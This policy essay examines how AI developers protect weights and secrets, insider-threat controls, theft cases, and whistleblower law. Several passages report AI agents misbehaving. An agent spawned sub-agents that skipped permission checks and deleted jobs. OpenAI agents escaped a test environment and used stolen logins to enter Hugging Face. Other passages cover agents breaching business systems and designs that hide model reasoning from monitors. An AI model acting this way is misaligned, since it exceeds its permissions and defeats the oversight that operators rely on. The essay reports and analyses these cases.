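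How Anthropic tests its defences gives some indication of what they are for. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page report, describes the test. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and achieves a real improvement in coding, offensive cyber or biology tasks. The company has long shown users only summaries of the model's reasoning by default. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it added a smaller model that condenses the text Claude writes between tool uses. Anthropic then trained models on the resulting transcripts to see how much they still learned.

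The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyber tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. Coding is commercially valuable and cyber skill is dangerous, so success there serves both motives. The safety case for these defences is strongest in biology, where they have shown the least success. Anthropic calls them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

Making a model's outputs harder to copy may also lead to more determined attempts to steal its weights. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes easier routes to its models' capabilities, including distillation.

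### How strong is security in practice?

No leading developer has shown that it can keep its weights from a capable state. According to ai.rud.is, in August 2026 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack methods from the scope of its protections, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such states. Outside estimates are rough but consistent with this. Gekker and colleagues estimated that an AI company was about a year away from SL3, which implies that a typical company had not reached it. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, put its fictional leading company's security at about SL2 in early 2026. That figure is an informed guess, since no outsider has published a full assessment of a company against RAND's scale.

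Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, including the traffic limits, approval by two people and hourly renewal of privileged logins. The company blacked out the report's caveats on six of the controls and did not say which six. Withholding the caveats denies attackers a list of weak points, but it prevents readers from judging whether the ten controls work.

One incident in the report shows how a gap can remain despite many controls. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the problem from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm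 this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee on such clusters.

The most public test came in October 2026, when researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said that the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

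The two accounts differ more about how serious the intrusion was and how the researchers behaved than about whether it happened. Cathedral stood to gain commercially from a dramatic result, and Anthropic from a modest one. Even by Cathedral's account, the agents did not get the weights, so the episode does not refute the claim that Anthropic guards them well. It raises more concern about algorithmic insights, which can appear in ordinary messages, and about outsiders recruiting staff, since salary records and private messages reveal a good deal about employees. A company can protect its weights much better than its office software, and the information in that software might be enough for a competitor.

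### What the law requires

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act directly requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This duty took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach it.

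The Act does not define "adequate", but the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show compliance, partly explains what it means. A company that signs must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and takes account of what its models can do. The code's measures include protecting stored weights, hardening the interfaces to them, and guarding against models that might copy themselves out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

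The Code exempts a model from these security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one. That exemption, like Google's allowance for similar models with weaker protection elsewhere, makes sense only if the purpose is to prevent harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, but a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so modest promises are safer for a company than ambitious ones. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Anthropic keeps its statutory commitments in a separate document, the Frontier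 Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, that document also covers the protection of weights.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model and no one was hurt, that provision would not require the company to report the theft.

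### Which motive explains which step?

Competition is enough to explain OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning, one of the few steps for which a company itself gave a competitive reason. It is also enough to explain most defences against distillation and the rules on internal conversations that OpenAI tightened after DeepSeek's rise. Companies can make a reasonable safety argument for defences against distillation, but they would want to stop rivals from copying a profitable model even if it had no dangerous capabilities.

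Anthropic and Google both set protection by how dangerous a model is rather than by its commercial value, which is harder to explain without a safety motive. This approach sometimes leads to less security than a competitive company would want, so it is unlikely to be just a cover for protecting trade secrets. It could still be a convenient way to justify spending less on security.

Several of the largest steps fit either motive. A company that cared only about its lead over competitors might also have installed most of the ASL-3 controls and carried out the April 2026 hardening. The narrowing of the insider standard and the 2026 revision could reflect an honest judgement about risk, a wish to keep releasing models, or both. Since 2025, the law and customers' expectations have also given companies reasons to announce security measures, whatever their managers care about.

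Better evidence would come from cases where the two motives would lead a company to act differently. One such case is an old model that can still help someone make a biological weapon. Once newer models have replaced it, it has little commercial value, but a thief could do as much harm with it as before. A company motivated by safety would keep guarding the model or delete it, while one motivated by competition would let the protection lapse. None of the five companies has published enough about how it stores retired models for outsiders to tell which it does.

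## Which insider controls serve both goals?

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access will steal, leak or sabotage what a company is protecting. Most defences against hackers do little about it, because the person already has access. An insider can also do damage without meaning to. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues for RAND rated obtaining algorithmic insights through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The methods include bribery, extortion and waiting for an employee to say too much at a conference. Even amateurs can use many of these methods, because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

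Security training, which RAND introduces at ISL2, is a cheap precaution against careless talk and takes little time away from research. Most of the stronger controls cost more, and some protect trade secrets much more than they prevent harm.

### Access, copying and logs

Requiring two people to approve access stops a dishonest employee, or someone using a stolen account, from acting alone. The rule fails if the two conspire, or if the second approves requests without reading them. Anthropic already applies it to its weights, and RAND adds it for the most sensitive insights at ISL4. The burden is fairly small for weights, since most staff can use a model without being able to copy it. It would be much larger for code and design documents, which researchers open all day. Two-person approval serves both competition and safety, but the reason to include senior executives is mainly safety.

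Need-to-know access limits how much any one person can give away, on purpose or by accident. RAND makes this compartmentalisation stricter at each level:

- At ISL2, teams avoid sharing sensitive research with colleagues who don't need it.
- At ISL3, the company sets up formal compartments with codewords, lists of authorised people and separate nondisclosure agreements, and its computer systems enforce them.
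- At ISL4, encryption and the operating system keep even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another. A spy who got a job at the company would reach one area of research.
- At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so strict compartments slow them down. A team that can't see another team's results may also repeat its failed experiments. The benefit of compartments is mostly competitive, because they mainly protect know-how that a well-equipped rival could use. They also help with safety when an insight would make a dangerous capability easy to reproduce.

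Compartments can also make a model harder to check, since someone judging its safety may need to know how several teams trained it. However, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the information governments and the public most need overlaps very little with trade secrets. Her examples included safety test results and a company's reasons for thinking its precautions sufficient. If she is right, a company can restrict access to its training methods without hiding its safety findings from its own staff.

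Limits on outgoing data work best for files as large as the weights, so RAND adds measures against smaller leaks at ISL3. Software scans outgoing data for sensitive material, staff can't use personal devices or removable drives for AI research, and the company controls screenshots and the clipboard. These measures can't stop people from remembering ideas, and they cause small delays in research, for example when a filter blocks a harmless file. Limits that keep weights inside the company serve both goals, while checks on documents mostly serve the competitive one unless the documents describe something dangerous.

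Logs of staff activity seldom stop a theft, but they help a company discover one, and staff who know about the logs may be less tempted. RAND's ISL3 includes software that flags unusual behaviour by an employee's account. At ISL4, the company also makes people take holidays and rotates their duties, because whoever takes over the job may notice irregularities. It also sets "canary traps", planting false information to help trace a leak.

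Logging takes up little research time, but false information could mislead honest researchers, and constant surveillance might drive some of them away. Logging serves both goals because the same records can expose an employee who copies weights for a rival and one who misuses a model to cause harm. They can also expose an employee who reports a danger, which is one reason it matters that RAND includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards. AI agents with staff-like access are also insiders, so companies need to limit and log what they do too.

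### Vetting, isolation and travel

Background vetting is meant to keep out applicants sent by a rival or a foreign state, and to identify people who would be easy to bribe or blackmail. RAND first calls for screening new hires at ISL3. At ISL5, staff need government clearance or an equivalent check before they can work with certain insights, and RAND calls even this an imperfect defence against planted employees. Vetting delays hiring but takes little research time once a person has started work. It serves both goals, because the company has reason to keep out a thief whatever the thief intends. Its main weakness is that a single check at hiring misses anyone a rival recruits later.

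Isolated facilities prevent insiders from sending data out over the internet and outsiders from listening in. ISL4 includes production networks with no outside connection, soundproof rooms, shielding against radio signals and a ban on bringing outside devices into secure research areas. It also rules out AI coding assistants that run on someone else's servers. A frontier developer could replace them with its own model running inside the facility, but would still lose easy access to outside software and colleagues elsewhere.

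RAND's experts disagreed about the physical measures, largely according to their backgrounds. Those from intelligence mostly considered the measures essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Isolation serves both safety and competition when it protects the weights of a dangerous model, but soundproofing every meeting about training methods is harder to justify on safety grounds.

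Restrictions on travel and remote work give foreign agents fewer chances to approach an employee, steal a laptop or overhear a call. ISL4 restricts foreign travel and allows remote work only from approved fixed locations. ISL5 bans all remote work on protected insights. These rules make it harder for researchers to attend conferences, work with outside collaborators and spend time with family abroad, so some would probably prefer to work elsewhere.

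Of all the controls, travel restrictions most clearly serve competition, because an ordinary researcher carries mainly knowledge abroad, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The safety case is stronger for restricting travel by the few people who can authorise access to those servers, since someone could threaten them while they are away.

### Where the costs jump

| Level | Main additions that affect staff | Effect on their work |
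|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on important computers | Hardly any |
| ISL2 | Informal need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures for people who leave | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal data classification and compartments, an insider-threat programme, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Two-person access to sensitive insights, isolated networks, rules on travel, relationships and publications | Reshapes daily work |
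| ISL5 | Cleared staff, no remote work, separate staff for each top compartment, on-site living quarters | Security comes before convenience and keeping systems running |

ISL3 is demanding, but an organisation that meets it is still recognisably a company. It sorts its information by sensitivity, screens new staff, watches for suspicious behaviour and follows a strict procedure when people leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that security-conscious firms in defence contracting and other regulated industries already take similar measures.

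The burden on staff rises most at ISL4. Controls below ISL4 mostly govern how people use the company's computers and documents, while ISL4 also governs where they travel, whom they know and what they say in public. To protect only its weights against a state, a company could place most of this burden on a small group of staff, but to protect its insights equally well, it would have to restrict almost everyone who does important research.

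A private firm may also need government help to implement some measures at ISL4 and ISL5. A company can't grant security clearances, and the hardened buildings that ISL5 requires may need official accreditation. Construction and vetting can take years, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need these levels to start preparing early.

It is uncertain how much each level would slow research. The RAND study compares burdens in general terms, and only one of its 20 experts had expertise in AI research. Their judgement of what spies can do therefore deserves more weight than their judgement of how much the controls would hinder researchers. Anthropic's productivity tests in its prototype isolated environments would be better evidence if the company published the results.

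### What have insiders taken?

Three cases from American AI companies have become public in some detail. Only one has led to a conviction, that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

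In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, as Miller (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

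The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding kept copying documents for almost a year. Screening at hiring would probably have found nothing, since he joined Google in 2019 and, by the prosecutors' account, began stealing three years later, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. His 2,000 pages would hardly have triggered a traffic limit designed to catch terabytes of weights. The ISL3 measures, such as checks on outgoing documents and alerts about unusual behaviour, fit this case much better. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says Google detected and reported the theft, but this did not recover the secrets.

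The second case involves two American rivals. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a confidentiality agreement, gaining unlawful access to data and committing fraud. The company alleges that he uploaded confidential material to personal storage in July 2025, three days before resigning to join OpenAI. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reports that he joined xAI when it had only about 20 engineers and that he had access to components across its whole technology stack. Need-to-know limits might have reduced how much he could take, although a start-up that small can rarely restrict each engineer to one part of the system.

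xAI says Li took its "entire code base", and Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that he faced a temporary restraining order and a criminal investigation. The company also says he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). These remain xAI's allegations.

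xAI's separate suit against OpenAI failed. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed it for good, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). That decision did not settle the claims against Li himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes Lin's warning that a different ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". Companies can try to stop a departing engineer from taking files, but they have much less power over what the engineer has learned.

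In the third case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) says OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers concluded AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. But limits on file access would not stop a device from recording a conversation. If the allegation is true, the relevant controls are searches for hidden devices and restrictions on who can enter the room.

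None of the three cases is known to involve stolen weights. Ding took hardware and infrastructure secrets, Li allegedly took code, and the recording device would have captured conversations. Two thefts by outsiders that Toner describes are not known to have involved weights either. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies. The main exceptions on record are the leaks of a Meta model's weights and perhaps a Mistral model's.

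The known insider threat is therefore mostly competitive, with insiders taking knowledge that would help a rival or a new business. Controls on documents and departing staff are the most relevant to this threat. A company that protected only its weights would be poorly prepared for another case like Ding's.

However, the cases that reach court over-represent thieves who take something a competitor can use and who are careless enough to get caught. Ding advertised his plans to investors, which someone stealing weights for an intelligence agency or a terrorist group would be unlikely to do. Weights may also be missing from the cases because companies guard them better. On safety grounds, the lack of cases involving weights is not a good reason to relax the controls on them, because a single theft of a sufficiently dangerous model could do more harm than all the known cases together.

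### Vetting by nationality

The espionage argument for treating citizens of a rival state differently is that their government has unusual influence over them. It can threaten relatives at home, offer money and careers, or appeal to patriotism. Ding, a Chinese national, applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. But the judge did not find enough evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government. Even if Ding had meant to, one case couldn't show how much more likely Chinese employees are to steal than others.

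The answer matters because almost everyone affected by a ban on citizens of a rival state would be innocent. Suppose 600 employees have access to a valuable secret, and 100 of them are citizens of a rival state. Each of those 100 has a 1 per cent chance of passing the secret on, and each of the other 500 has a 0.2 per cent chance.

- Expected leakers with no new rule: 100 × 0.01 + 500 × 0.002 = 2
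- After barring the 100 citizens of the rival state: 500 × 0.002 = 1
- After cutting access to 150 people with the same mix of nationalities: 25 × 0.01 + 125 × 0.002 = 0.5

The ban halves the expected number of leakers, but it shuts out about 99 loyal people for each disloyal one. Limiting access to people who need it leaves half as many expected leakers as the ban does, without singling anyone out, if 150 people can do the work. With these numbers, the ban would do better only if citizens of the rival state were more than 15 times as likely as their colleagues to leak. Nobody has reliable figures for the real risk. A state that knew about the ban could also recruit citizens of other countries.

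A company that recruits worldwide could lose a lot of talent by turning away Chinese scientists and engineers. Toner warns against making policy as if Chinese advances came only from theft, because Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative. The company would lose their ideas, and some of them might join the rivals it fears. Toner also notes that algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries when researchers change jobs, so dismissing people who already know the secrets could spread them faster.

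US law forbids most employers from discriminating by national origin, except in jobs covered by official national security requirements. A company could still introduce a nationality test indirectly if it relied on US security clearances at ISL5. These are normally open only to citizens, so most foreign staff would be excluded from the company's most protected work. RAND also allows an equivalent check, which could be fairer.

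Nationality vetting serves the goal of keeping a national lead much better than the goal of preventing harm. If a company fears that a particular government will copy American technology, that country's citizens are an obvious group to examine, but an American employee with the same access could also misuse a dangerous model. A company concerned about both risks could require all staff to declare outside jobs, financial interests and contacts with foreign governments, and then investigate individual conflicts. Ding's undisclosed roles at two Chinese companies would have given Google a more specific reason to investigate him than his nationality did.

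## When do rules against leaks suppress safety warnings?

A typical confidentiality rule forbids employees to share sensitive information outside the company without permission, whatever their purpose. An engineer who sends a training method to a regulator because it looks dangerous breaks the same rule as one who sends it to a rival.

Many safety warnings don't conflict with rules against leaks because they don't require company secrets. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and gave one such warning, that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify at a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A warning about a particular model is harder to give without them, because regulators and outside experts will want evidence before they act.

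Toner's view that the public rarely needs trade secrets is probably right about safety test results. It is less convincing when the danger lies in the technique itself. Developers now detect bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A new design might make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read. The details of that design would be valuable to a rival and would also be the best evidence for a warning.

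Compartmentalisation has a second effect, since fewer people know enough to notice a problem in the first place. Suppose, as an invented example, that a danger is visible only to someone who knows both how researchers changed a model's training and how it behaved in an unusual test. The company has 300 researchers. Each one who knows both facts has an independent 5 per cent chance of recognising the danger and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then:

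- If all 300 know both facts: 1 − 0.95³⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent
- If each fact reaches a random tenth of the staff, so that about three people know both: 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent
- If the company also clears 20 reviewers to see both: 1 − 0.95²³, or 69 per cent

Fear of dismissal lowers the chance of a warning more when few people know about the problem. If it halves each person's chance of reporting, the chance that someone reports stays above 99.9 per cent in the open company but falls from 69 to 44 per cent in the one with strict compartments. Colleagues share blind spots and take cues from each other, so the real chance in the open company would be lower. Still, a company with strict compartments depends heavily on a few people being willing to speak up.

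### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were alleged to have shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Two of the three, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on an unusually sensitive investigation. In July OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

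OpenAI has given the same reason for the dismissals throughout, but has never made it specific. When the news broke, the company said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said publicly that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

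The researchers had published their own account the day before OpenAI's statement. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, describe three different situations:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while the investigation went on.
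- Balesni was working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that he consulted his managers, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. He believes that OpenAI put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

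All three deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it raised. They say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never put that allegation to them.

Several facts that would settle the dispute are not public. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or which written rule they broke. OpenAI says the policies were clear, but Korbak says they were still changing. No one has shown whether OpenAI tolerated the same conduct from employees whose outside contacts had nothing to do with safety. That comparison would be strong evidence about its motive.

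OpenAI may have had a good reason to act. An investigation into a break-in can produce details of internal systems and unfixed flaws, which a company has to control even when it trusts the recipient. An employer may also have legal and privacy reasons not to publish its case against former staff. But if Wang's account is accurate, the incident was a minor accident that she reported herself, which would be a surprising reason to dismiss her immediately. The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI punished a safety warning or merely enforced its rules.

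The effect on other employees depends less on who is right, because staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which contacts are safe. The cautious response is to avoid outside experts altogether. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with have already become afraid to speak, though the three have an obvious interest in that claim. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company.

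### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Information first reported the firings, and The Decoder covered them in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who later published the case for protecting American AI secrets from states, had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies. He shared it with board members after a serious security incident.

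In a podcast interview in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that he was being fired rather than just warned because of the security memo. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure. If his account is right, the company used a rule meant to protect its secrets against someone who was warning that they were badly protected.

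In May 2024, a month after the two dismissals, press reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI then withdrew the terms and released former employees from them.

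A confidentiality agreement can keep a dangerous technique from spreading, but a non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets, so it adds nothing to security, whether the motive is competition or safety. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious AI risks. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them came from activity that was still legal.

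### Is it safe to train very advanced AI in secret?

Kokotajlo made a broader case against secrecy in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task. He expected that a company that built AGI would hide its strongest systems for some time while using them to speed up its own research. Perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which of the checkers' concerns to take seriously.

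That group could easily make mistakes, because its members would be in a hurry, have a stake in the project, and lack outside scientists who might find errors in their reasoning. They would also hold enormous power over everyone who did not know what they had built. Kokotajlo's worry is therefore about compartmentalisation that excludes almost the whole world.

The main argument against openness is that it helps reckless rivals. If a careful company reveals what its new system can do and how it works, a less careful one may catch up, skip the safety work and win the race. Kokotajlo once thought openness was harmful for much the same reason, but changed his mind.

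Whether rules against leaks suppress safety warnings depends largely on what the company discloses. It could publish its models' capabilities, its test results and its reasons for thinking the models safe, while keeping weights and training methods secret. Outside scientists could then criticise the evidence and reasoning without rivals learning how to build the models. Rivals would still benefit somewhat, because they would learn which approaches work and are worth funding. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, yet DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model about four months later.

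Publishing technical details to support a safety warning is worthwhile if outsiders are likely to find a serious error and rivals would gain only a few weeks. The case against publishing is stronger when the evidence of danger would also show others how to build the dangerous system, as with a design that makes a model's reasoning unreadable. The practical choice is then usually who should receive the details, since both publication and complete secrecy carry large risks.

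### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws make that choice by listing who may receive reports. The main laws affecting AI companies differ in whom they protect and what those people may report.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected violations of law | Government, or people in the company with power to act |
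| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, and failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |
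| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors and contractors' staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | The company, national authorities or EU bodies, and in limited cases the public |

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls § 1102.5 the most important existing law for staff at frontier companies, but notes that it doesn't cover serious dangers that break no law. SB 53 partly fills the gap. It forbids companies to adopt any rule or contract that prevents a protected report, and such a report can apparently include confidential technical detail as well as general concerns. However, reports are protected only if the danger involves a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed the group of eligible employees,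 according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

The two Californian laws work better together than either does alone. Because SB 53 makes safety frameworks binding, a company that breaks a promise in its framework may be breaking the law. An engineer with no safety duties could then report the violation under § 1102.5. Weak protection of unreleased weights could be such a violation if it fell short of what the framework promised. This gives companies another reason to promise little in their frameworks.

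The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal.

The proposed federal act would protect more people and a wider range of warnings than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The full Senate had not yet passed one, and the amendment's fate was undecided.

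Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, even if the report contained technical detail. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court for reinstatement and double back pay. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, identify a weakness in the definition of a reportable danger. A danger counts only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it, so the company could point to almost any response and argue that the employee had no protection.

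Gitau and colleagues campaign for a stronger version of the bill, but the gaps they identify are real. The bill doesn't mention equity, which can be worth far more than salary, or the visas of foreign staff whose right to remain depends on their employer. It also applies only after someone has spoken up. The US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that broad confidentiality agreements deter reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company merely for imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the commission, and one such case led to an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI.

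EU law deals with secrets most directly. A report that meets the Whistleblower Directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets, provided the person had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The Directive also protects people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. These protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office already had a confidential reporting channel by then. Because the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, a memo like Aschenbrenner's could now be the basis for a protected report. A researcher in San Francisco could also send one, but would probably struggle to use EU law to reverse a dismissal in California.

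None of these laws lists a private evaluator such as METR as a recipient, so the laws offer little help to an employee whose employer objects to how they spoke to an outside auditor. Korbak and Balesni also say they were doing their ordinary jobs, which is different from reporting wrongdoing. An evaluator's employee who finds that a developer has misreported test results would also usually have no protection against that developer under the proposed federal act, because the developer is not their employer.

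### Protected channels to cleared recipients

A company could keep strict rules against leaks and still let employees report full technical details to a few people outside the management chain. The recipients would need security vetting, enough expertise to judge the evidence, and no financial interest in the company or its rivals. They might work for a government institute, a regulator or an approved evaluator. To make theft harder, they could read the material inside the company's secure facility and take away only their conclusions.

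American intelligence agencies have long needed a similar channel for classified information. Under a 1998 law, an employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from the committees a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. A channel for AI companies should not depend on anyone who might be the subject of a report or who answers to that person.

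Every extra person who can receive safety warnings is another target for spies, and a dishonest employee could try to pass off a leak as a warning. A short list of named recipients limits both risks. It also makes the rule against leaks easier to enforce, because an employee with a safe way to report a danger has a much weaker excuse for sending secrets elsewhere.

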